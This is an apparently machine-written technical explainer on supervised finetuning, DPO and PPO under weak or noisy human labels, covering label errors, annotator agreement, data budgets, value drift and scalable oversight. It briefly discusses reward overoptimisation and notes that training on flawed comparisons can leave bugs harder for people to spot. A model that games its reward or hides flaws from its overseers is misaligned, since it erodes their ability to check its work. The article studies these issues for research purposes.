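# Supervised finetuning and preference optimisation under weak or noisy human supervision

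## The two stages of training after pretraining

Supervised finetuning and preference optimisation are the two standard methods for turning a pretrained language model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are prompts paired with written answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from comparisons, which are judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. People supply many of these demonstrations and comparisons, known as labels, and other language models supply the rest. Both make mistakes, and more of them as tasks get harder, since someone who can judge a short summary may be unable to check a long proof or a database query. A weak supervisor is a person or model that labels a task less accurately than the model in training could perform it.

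Researchers disagree about how much either method achieves under a weak supervisor. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, found that SFT on flawed demonstrations still worked to a degree, but that preference optimisation on flawed comparisons then added almost nothing. Other researchers reported in the same year that preference optimisation on weak data improved a model that SFT on the same data had made worse. The loss functions, the quantities that training reduces, may partly explain these results, because a wrong label affects each method's loss differently.

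### From a pretrained model to an assistant

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these steps, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, explain. For an answer of $T$ tokens it is

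$$\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_1$, $y_2$ and so on for the tokens in order.

Pretraining sets a model's parameters by training it to predict a very large body of text, mostly from the internet and books. The resulting model predicts documents well but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

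Lambert describes much of the training after pretraining as elicitation, drawing out abilities the model already has. He thinks this description fits light training better than the compute-heavy reinforcement learning of recent frontier models. To the extent that the description is accurate, a supervisor less able than the model can still be useful, because the labels need not contain all the knowledge that the finished model will show.

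The usual order of the stages comes from InstructGPT, the OpenAI system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors first provided demonstrations, and the researchers finetuned the pretrained model GPT-3 on a dataset of these with about 13,000 training prompts. For a second dataset, of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine model-written answers to each prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons to score answers, and then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, with no further human labels, to make the finetuned model's answers score higher.

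Training recipes have since grown. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used about a million demonstrations and about a million comparisons, followed by reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can verify. Leading models now go through many rounds of such training. Tasks with automatic verification, including much of mathematics, don't need a human judge, but many other tasks can't be checked this way, and for those developers still depend on demonstrations and comparisons.

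### Learning from demonstrations

SFT minimises the average negative log-probability of the demonstrated answers. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and answers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each demonstrated token. Using natural logarithms, a token that the model gives probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while a token given 0.02 adds 3.91. Training lowers the total by making each demonstrated token more probable given the tokens before it.

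The loss contains no term for whether a token is correct. Suppose a pretrained model is asked "What is 17 × 6?" and gives the correct answer, 102, a probability of 0.9 and the wrong answer, 112, a probability of 0.02. For simplicity, treat each answer as a single token. A demonstration that answers 102 then has a loss of 0.11 and changes the model very little, while one that answers 112 has a loss of 3.91 and pushes the model strongly towards the error. Training therefore pushes the model hardest where it disagrees with the demonstration, which helps if the model is wrong but does harm if the demonstrator is. Other demonstrations affect the same parameters and may counteract an isolated mistake, but they do not protect against a mistake that many of them share.

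SFT has a second limitation, which would remain even if every demonstration were perfect. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's preceding text, but in use it must continue its own text. Zhao and colleagues point out that errors that arise only in the model's own continuations can therefore go uncorrected. Demonstrations also do not include examples of what to avoid, so wrong answers lose probability during SFT only because the probabilities must sum to one.

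### Learning from comparisons

A comparison judges whole answers, and it marks one of them as worse. To turn such judgements into a training signal, researchers need an assumption about how a labeller's choices relate to the quality of the answers. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each answer a number $r(x,y)$, its reward, and makes the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B depend on the difference between their rewards:

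$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability.

This model allows for some mistakes. If two answers are nearly equal in quality, it predicts that the labeller will choose the worse one almost half the time. It does not allow for a labeller who often chooses the worse of two very unequal answers, for instance because the worse one is longer or sounds more confident. A model fitted to such choices will assign higher rewards to longer or more confident-sounding answers. Some later versions of the method add an explicit rate of mistaken labels.

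Real rewards are unknown, so developers estimate them. They usually start from the SFT model and add an output layer that produces a single number. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ for the rejected one, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss of this reward model as

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

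Here $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the comparisons. The loss is the negative log-probability of the labeller's choices under the Bradley-Terry model, and it falls as the reward model scores the preferred answers higher relative to the rejected ones.

### Maximising reward without moving too far

The next step is to change the language model so that its answers earn high rewards. Developers do not maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, normally the SFT model:

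$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is computed by sampling answers from the current model, taking the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under the current model than under the reference model, and averaging the results. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the current model concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely produces. Suppose the reference model answers the multiplication question with 102 in 20% of cases and 112 in the other 80%. Increasing the share of 102 to 40% gives a divergence of 0.10, and increasing it to 90% gives 1.15.

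The regularisation strength $\beta$ controls how heavily that movement is penalised. At the optimum of the penalised objective, the odds of one answer against another equal their odds under the reference model multiplied by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. The table applies this formula to the same example, with a reward difference of 1 between the two answers. In one column the reward model scores the answer 102 above the answer 112, and in the other it mistakenly scores 112 above 102.

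| $\beta$ | Factor applied to the odds | Share of correct answers if the reward favours 102 | Share of correct answers if the reward favours 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 23% | 17% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

A large $\beta$ limits the damage from a mistaken reward, but it also preserves most of the reference model's own errors. If those errors came from bad demonstrations in the first stage, correcting them requires a large change, which a strong penalty prevents. The calculation here starts from a share of 20%, and the reward difference and $\beta$ affect the result only through their ratio, so a value of $\beta$ such as 0.1 is high or low only relative to the scale of the rewards. In practice, training also stops before it reaches the optimum.

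According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in what the model writes. Staying near those answers guards against overoptimisation, in which further training raises the learned or judged reward while the true quality of the answers falls. A reward model is estimated from a limited set of comparisons, so strong enough maximisation will favour answers that it scores too highly. Ye and colleagues suspect that overoptimisation caused the poor results of preference optimisation in their experiments.

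Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that InstructGPT used to maximise the penalised reward. Reinforcement learning is necessary because the model generates text by choosing discrete tokens, and one cannot differentiate the reward through those choices. The current model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the procedure subtracts the KL penalty. A separate learned value function predicts the score. PPO then makes the tokens in an answer more probable if it scored better than predicted and less probable if it scored worse.

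Left unchecked, a single update of this kind can change the model far too much. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipped objective to prevent that, which *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) states for each token as

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big).$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability before the update, and the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the result was than expected. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% does not increase the objective further. The clip restrains how far each update moves the model, and the KL penalty restrains the model's total distance from the reference model, but neither corrects a wrong reward.

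### Direct preference optimisation

PPO requires a reward model, a value function and a constant supply of new answers from the model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can pursue the same penalised objective with an ordinary classification loss on the comparisons. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), follows from the objective in four steps.

The first step is to find the model that would maximise the objective for a given reward $r$. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimisation of the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Up to a term that does not depend on $\pi$, this average is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution

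$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible model.

This formula gives the best model in terms of the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model:

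$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Calculating the constant $Z(x)$ would take a great deal of computation, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same in both, cancels.

Finally, one replaces the unknown best model with the model in training. Let $s_\theta(x,y)$ be the log-ratio $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which is positive when training has made an answer more probable than it was under the reference model. The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the observed choices:

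$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

$\beta s_\theta(x,y)$ acts as the reward, so the language model serves as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. DPO and PPO share an objective but differ in practice. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, and Zhao and colleagues note that it can leave failures uncorrected if they appear only in the model's own new answers. PPO keeps generating new answers, which exposes such failures but also gives the model more chances to find answers that the reward model scores too highly.

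The multiplication example shows how a wrong label changes the DPO loss. The reference model again gives 102 a probability of 0.2 and 112 a probability of 0.8. Suppose training has brought both to 0.5, and let $\beta = 1$ for simplicity. The log-ratio is $\log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92$ for 102 and $\log(0.5/0.8) = -0.47$ for 112, a difference of 1.39. If the labeller correctly prefers 102, the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.39) = 0.22$. If the label is flipped, the difference changes sign and the loss is $-\log\sigma(-1.39) = 1.61$.

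The gradient of the loss determines the update. For a single pair, a step that reduces the loss moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where the weight $w$ is the probability that the model's implicit rewards currently assign to the opposite choice. With the correct label $w$ is 0.2, and the update favours 102 over 112. With the flipped label the two answers trade places in the brackets, so the update favours 112 over 102, and $w$ is 0.8. The wrong label reverses the direction of the update and makes it four times as strong, because it contradicts an ordering that the model has partly learned. At this point in training, one flipped copy of the pair would cancel four correct copies. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the weights would be 0.47 and 0.53, so the reversal would remain but the two updates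 would be nearly equal in strength.

A comparison can also be correct when both answers are wrong. If the correct answer is 102, a labeller who prefers 112 to 1,002 has ranked the two correctly by their distance from it, and DPO will shift the model's preference away from the worse mistake. SFT on either answer would train the model to produce an error. Comparisons therefore require less of a supervisor than demonstrations do, at least in this respect, because the supervisor has to rank two answers correctly but need not be able to write a good one.

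## What each stage contributes when the labels are good

To judge how much damage wrong labels do, we need to know what each stage achieves when most labels are right. Early evidence comes from InstructGPT, for which Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to compare answers from models at different stages of training. The contractors liked plain GPT-3 least, then GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt, then GPT-3 after SFT. They liked best the models also trained with reinforcement learning on comparisons. At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, they preferred the final model's answers to the SFT model's about 73% of the time.

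These percentages do not measure how much each stage contributed to the gain. The final model beat prompted GPT-3 in 71% of direct comparisons, about as often as it beat the SFT model, even though the SFT model ranked higher than prompted GPT-3. The second stage, reinforcement learning, also lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some pretraining text back in. A stronger KL penalty worked less well because it reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on two of the tests.

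The contractors had passed a screening test and could ask the researchers questions, yet two of them comparing the same answers still agreed only 73% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences to those who had, so the models had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained them.

InstructGPT's second stage used new labels in addition to the demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show what the contractors would have achieved by putting the same effort into writing more demonstrations.

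### Dividing a fixed number of labels

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied that question by fixing the total number of labels and varying how many were demonstrations. They worked mainly with the pretrained models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and trained a separate model for each of four tasks.

| Task | Source of the labels | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Summaries of Reddit posts, and comparisons of such summaries | How often GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, preferred the answer to a reference summary |
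| Helpfulness | Rated answers from two public datasets | How often GPT-4o preferred the answer to a reference answer |
| Instruction following | Datasets built for Tülu 3 | Share of checkable instructions obeyed |
| School mathematics | Solutions written by GPT-4o, and model-written solutions scored by GPT-4o | Share of correct final answers |

The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, with each demonstration or comparison counting as one example. Demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the total. The researchers ran SFT first and then DPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1, and never used the same prompt in both stages. They carried out more than 1,000 training runs, including those with smaller models and a second preference method.

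With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. As the number of examples grew, the best mixtures contained a larger share of comparisons, often three for every demonstration, as long as some demonstrations remained. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75%.

That last result is odd because the larger dataset had more of both kinds of data. It held 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, while the smaller one held 1,250 and 3,750, so the greater value of a comparison cannot by itself explain the tie. Performance may have levelled off by then, or long training on demonstrations may have left DPO with less to improve. Either way, thousands of extra demonstrations of ordinary quality improved performance very little.

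The advantage of comparisons also varied by task. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (Thakkar, 2024) reports more than 300 experiments, also including some cases in which SFT outperformed preference optimisation. Raghavendra and colleagues tested only models of up to 10 billion parameters and, to save computation, trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Their exact ratios may therefore not carry over to larger systems.

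### Why preference optimisation needs some demonstrations first

Raghavendra and colleagues skipped SFT and applied DPO directly to pretrained models. Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters improved little or not at all on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model eventually improved at summarisation and instruction following, but made only modest progress in mathematics. SFT, by contrast, improved models of every size as the data grew.

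A few demonstrations fixed this. The researchers kept the total at 10,000 examples and compared using 10%, 1% and none of them for SFT. Using less than 10% for SFT raised mathematics performance by 15 to 20%, while instruction following improved more gradually. The pattern was similar with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers labelled as desirable or undesirable.

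To find out what had gone wrong, they read 50 answers from each model. The task required numbered steps followed by a final number on a line of its own. The pretrained model often replied with a word or a short phrase, although its instructions described the format. In one problem a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together, one of which costs $33 and the other twice as much. The correct price is $104. The four models answered as follows:

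| Training | Answer to the problem |
|---|---|
| None after pretraining | "$200", with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Correct format, but subtracted the $5 and reached $94 |
| 10,000 comparisons | Numbered steps that repeated one meaningless line and reached no answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | Correct format and the correct answer, $104 |

One problem is weak evidence, but the average answer lengths fit the same explanation. Answers in the training data averaged 457 characters. The model given both kinds of training averaged 446, while the model trained on comparisons alone averaged 568, and much of its text was rambling.

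Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the failure to the gap between the required format and the pretrained model's usual output. In DPO without SFT, the pretrained model is the reference model, so the KL penalty discourages the new format. Suppose the reference model produces the required format once in a million answers, and using it raises the reward by 1. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best model under the penalised objective has about 22,000 times the odds of using the format, but still uses it in only about 2% of answers. If a little SFT has first raised the frequency to one in a hundred, the same reward brings it above 99%. When the researchers lowered $\beta$ in DPO on the pretrained model, mathematics scores did rise slightly.

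The comparisons themselves may be a second cause. Whatever the chosen and rejected answers have in common largely cancels in a DPO update. The mathematics comparisons paired answers from a Llama model already finetuned on 1,000 demonstrations, and many pairs presumably used the numbered format on both sides. Such a pair can teach a model which working is better, but it does little to teach the format, which every demonstration teaches. Because the answers came from that model, the runs with no SFT still depended on 1,000 demonstrations that the budget did not count.

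The finding applies to training on a fixed set of preference labels. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that developers of some recent reasoning models have improved pretrained models through reinforcement learning without SFT. Whether SFT should come before reinforcement learning when the labels are weak is a separate question.

### What the labels cost

Counting a demonstration and a comparison as equal favours demonstrations if they cost more to produce. For the mathematics task, Raghavendra and colleagues paid GPT-4o's provider about $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison. At those prices, a budget of $23 buys the following:

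| Share of the money spent on demonstrations | Demonstrations | Comparisons (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 75% | 7,500 | 5,200 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 10,500 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 15,700 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 18,800 |
| 0% | 0 | 20,900 |

One demonstration costs about as much as two comparisons. Comparisons were already the better use of a large budget when the two cost the same, so this price difference strengthens the case for them, as long as enough demonstrations remain to establish the format. The researchers also redrew their results for price ratios from ten to one down to one to five. Demonstrations beyond the first few were worthwhile only when the budget was small or when a demonstration cost much less than a comparison.

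Human labels may differ less in price. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison. These prices are for fairly simple work, and an expert would presumably charge far more to write a long proof.

These results don't show what to do when the supervisor is weak, because the labels were good. The mathematics labels came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the ones in training. It wrote several solutions to each problem for the demonstrations, and the researchers kept only those with the correct final answer. For the comparisons, it scored solutions against a rubric for format and correctness. The human comparisons of summaries were less certain, since Ouyang and colleagues cite agreement of about 73% even between researchers in the project that collected them, but that is ordinary disagreement over a task people can do. Raghavendra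 and colleagues never varied the error rate. If errors spoil comparisons faster than demonstrations, the best mixture could shift back towards SFT, and if they spoil demonstrations faster, it could shift further away from SFT. Ye and colleagues did vary label quality, by running DPO on both unreliable labels and oracle labels, which are computed from known correct answers.

### Which stage sets a model's values

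Besides accuracy and format, models can also learn positions on contested subjects from their labels. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined when models acquire the positions they express on subjects such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The researchers put 550 questions on 11 topics to models at intervals during training, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral towards or opposing the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%. The study measured change as the difference in the average probability of each stance between the start and the end of a stage.

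The researchers first ran SFT on four pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used two public datasets, neither of which was meant to teach opinions. WildChat consists of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI chatbot, and Alpaca of machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, SFT on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca instead raised its probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes match the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, many because the chatbot had declined to answer, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive.

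Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference optimisation, using two popular sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They tried PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model, and concluded that all three caused little or no change in values. However, SimPO on UltraFeedback raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, more than the 0.15 change that SFT on Alpaca had produced on immigration. Most of the other changes they list for UltraFeedback were 0.20 or below.

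They suggest this is because the two answers in a standard pair usually take nearly the same position and differ in style, such as tone or length. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset, one in which the supporting answer was always chosen and one in which the opposing answer was. On abortion, DPO with UltraFeedback had moved no stance by more than 0.13. When the smallest Llama model, already finetuned on WildChat, was trained on the new pairs, DPO raised its support by 0.84 with the first version and its opposition by 0.90 with the second. So preference optimisation can overturn positions set by SFT if the answers in each pair take clearly different positions.

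Bhatia and colleagues' conclusions about the algorithms are weaker. On immigration, the same model barely moved under PPO and moved only slightly under SimPO, whereas DPO raised support by 0.53. They attribute the smaller changes to PPO's KL penalty and to a feature of SimPO's loss that shrinks the updates once the chosen answer is sufficiently more probable than the rejected one. But DPO's learning rate, which scales each update, was 20 times as high as that of the other two methods, and this could account for some of the gap. PPO did move the model finetuned on Alpaca by 0.37 towards opposing immigration. Even that figure may be wrong, because the paper reports identical changes for a Llama and a Qwen model on every topic, which looks like a copying error.

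Evidence from much larger models supports the same conclusion about SFT. In 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared the results with the released models, which had also gone through further training stages. The two kinds of model scored very similarly on tests of ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating at programming tasks. The team cautioned against extending the result to other model families. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind researchers reported that removing demonstrations with an unwanted trait often did surprisingly little to remove the trait from the model. A supervisor's bias in the demonstrations may therefore be hard to filter out. Comparisons will do little to correct it unless the paired answers differ in that bias and the supervisor chooses the less biased one.

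## How demonstrations and comparisons go wrong

The harm from wrong labels depends partly on how many there are and partly on whether they follow a pattern. An error is random if its likelihood does not depend on the content of the answer. Someone who clicks the wrong button in 5% of comparisons makes random errors, provided the slip is equally likely for every pair. A systematic error recurs on the same kind of answer, so a model can learn it. Someone who picks the longer answer even when it is worse makes systematic errors, and so does a demonstrator who mishandles negative numbers in every solution.

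For comparisons the distinction has an exact form. Let $z$ be the label that someone gives to the answers $y_0$ and $y_1$, and let $z^*$ be the correct label. The error rate on that pair is

$$\eta(x,y_0,y_1) = P(z \neq z^* \mid x, y_0, y_1).$$

Errors are random if the error rate $\eta$ is the same for every pair and no error makes another more likely. They are systematic if $\eta$ is higher for pairs with a recognisable feature, such as the worse answer being longer. Pairs of answers close in quality are an intermediate case, because people misjudge them more often, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so $\eta$ is not constant. But if those mistakes favour no particular kind of answer, they contain no pattern for a model to learn.

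Both definitions require a correct label, but sometimes there isn't one. Two people who prefer different poems disagree without either being wrong. Preference datasets mix such disagreements with mistakes. For example, *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for testing preference methods on simulated labels, also collected human comparisons and told labellers to consider both the accuracy of an answer and their own aesthetics.

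Some labellers have no settled view, so their labels reflect neither a mistake nor a taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the question. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper found that labellers' inconsistencies in two datasets were biased in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

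### What a majority vote can repair

Suppose ten people label the same 1,000 comparisons and each mislabels 30% of them. Their errors might be independent, or they might all mislabel the same 300 pairs, perhaps because the worse answer in those pairs is longer.

| Result of the vote | Independent errors | Errors on the same 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 850 | 700 |
| Five votes each | 103 | 0 |
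| Majority wrong | 47 | 300 |
| Wrong labels after a coin toss settles the ties | 99 | 300 |
| How often two labellers agree | 58% | 100% |

Voting removes two-thirds of the independent errors but none of the shared ones. The labellers with shared errors also agree perfectly, so anyone who judged the two groups by their agreement would choose the group with shared errors.

Independent errors are easier to outvote in demonstrations with a short final answer than in comparisons. Everyone who mislabels a comparison gives the same wrong label, whereas people who miscalculate a sum often reach different totals. Suppose ten demonstrators each erred independently on 30% of problems, and no two wrong totals matched. The most common answer would be right unless nine or more of them erred, which would happen about once in 7,000 problems. Taking the most common answer doesn't work for essays or programs,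 because two good ones rarely match.

Developers often don't have labellers vote on comparisons. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. A vote among three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

### How often labellers agree

Most published figures for agreement between people lie between 65% and 80%. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test on 209 pairs in which labellers could also call the answers equal, so chance agreement there is nearer a third.

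| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened labellers with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened labellers with each other | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with each other | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| *AlpacaFarm* | One person with the majority of three others | 66% |
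| *AlpacaFarm* | A pool of model judges with the majority of three people | 65% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | Trained experts with members of the public | 70% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | Trained experts with a judge based mainly on GPT-4 | 64% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* | Members of the public with the same judge | 44% |

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The weighted version, which counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, both public preference datasets.

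Part of the disagreement is about small differences. In the test of 209 pairs, the experts and the public gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so they mostly disagreed about whether either answer was better. Agreement on the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues studied ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. When the researchers discussed pairs, their agreement reached about 95%. This suggests that many of their disagreements came from oversights, although people also give way to one another in discussion.

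These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Suppose that every pair has a correct label and two people agree on 73% of pairs. On the other 27%, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy is 86.5% if they are right whenever they agree and 13.5% if they are wrong whenever they agree. The agreement rate alone cannot rule out any average accuracy between these two.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how errors are related. Suppose labellers judge summaries correctly 82% of the time, researchers do so 84% of the time, and all of them err independently. Labellers would then agree with each other on about 70% of pairs and with researchers on 72%. Researchers would agree with each other on 73%, and a majority vote of three labellers would match a researcher on 78%. These numbers are close to what Stiennon and colleagues measured in their training data, so much of the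 disagreement could come from independent errors. But mistakes that labellers and researchers share count as agreement, so the measurements would look just as good even if there were many shared mistakes.

Annotators share some tendencies that are easy to find. In *AlpacaFarm*, people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. Choosing the best of 16 answers with a reward model trained on preference labels then raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Preferring the longer answer is an error only when that answer is worse, and the agreement figures don't measure how often that happened.

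### Is judging easier than doing?

The usual argument for relying on comparisons under weak supervision is that judging an answer is easier than producing one, so people's comparisons are more accurate than their demonstrations. On this argument, training on comparisons can make a model better at the task than the people who demonstrated it.

Leike and colleagues set out much of this reasoning in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems on rewards learned from people. They assume that for many tasks, though not all, judging the result is easier than producing it. They support this with an analogy from mathematics: finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They argue that demonstrations require the user to know roughly the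 best way to do a task, so imitating them does not usually lead to performance far above human level. With a learned reward, the user judges only outcomes, and the system has to discover which actions lead to good ones.

The weakest step in the case for comparisons is the inference that they are more accurate because they are easier. Leike and colleagues define ease by the labour, effort or number of insights required, and a label that takes less effort can still be wrong more often. Demonstrators can also keep to what they know, while someone comparing two answers has to judge whatever the model wrote.

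Short factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, are a poor case for the argument that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Someone who knows that it is Canberra can write the answer as easily as recognise it, and someone who believes it is Sydney will get both the demonstration and the comparison wrong. Leike and colleagues concede that their assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, though they expect it to hold again once the user also wants an explanation. Comparisons will still look more accurate than demonstrations on short factual questions. If people know the answers to 70% of them and guess on the rest, they will choose correctly between a right and a wrong answer 85% of the time, but the additional 15 points come from luck and contain no information. Training on these comparisons can strengthen a general habit of stating facts the model has already learned,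 but it cannot supply a fact that neither the model nor its supervisors know.

If a labeller has a test that triggers the hidden bug in a long program, running it takes seconds, and judging the program is far easier than writing it. Without such a test, the labeller has to trace the code looking for a failure that nobody has described. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sinha and others in which language models often failed to expose subtly wrong programs, even for problems they could solve correctly themselves. A labeller without a good test can still rank a program that runs above one that crashes, but may well prefer a tidy program with the bug to a clumsy one without it. Training on such labels improves the features that labellers can see, but may also make the remaining bugs harder for people to find.

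The argument looks stronger for reasoning in an unfamiliar field. A layperson who could not write a sound legal argument may still notice that one of two arguments contradicts itself. Partial expertise also helps. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) consider specialists who can rule out an answer without knowing the right one, such as a cardiologist who says that a patient's illness is not a heart disease. They derive an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy from such eliminations. When questions have four options and the model is right 80% of the time, 3.5 eliminations give as precise an estimate as one full answer. The method needs multiple-choice questions and specialists who are reliable within their own field. A person with no relevant expertise has to rely on consistency, style and trust in the source.

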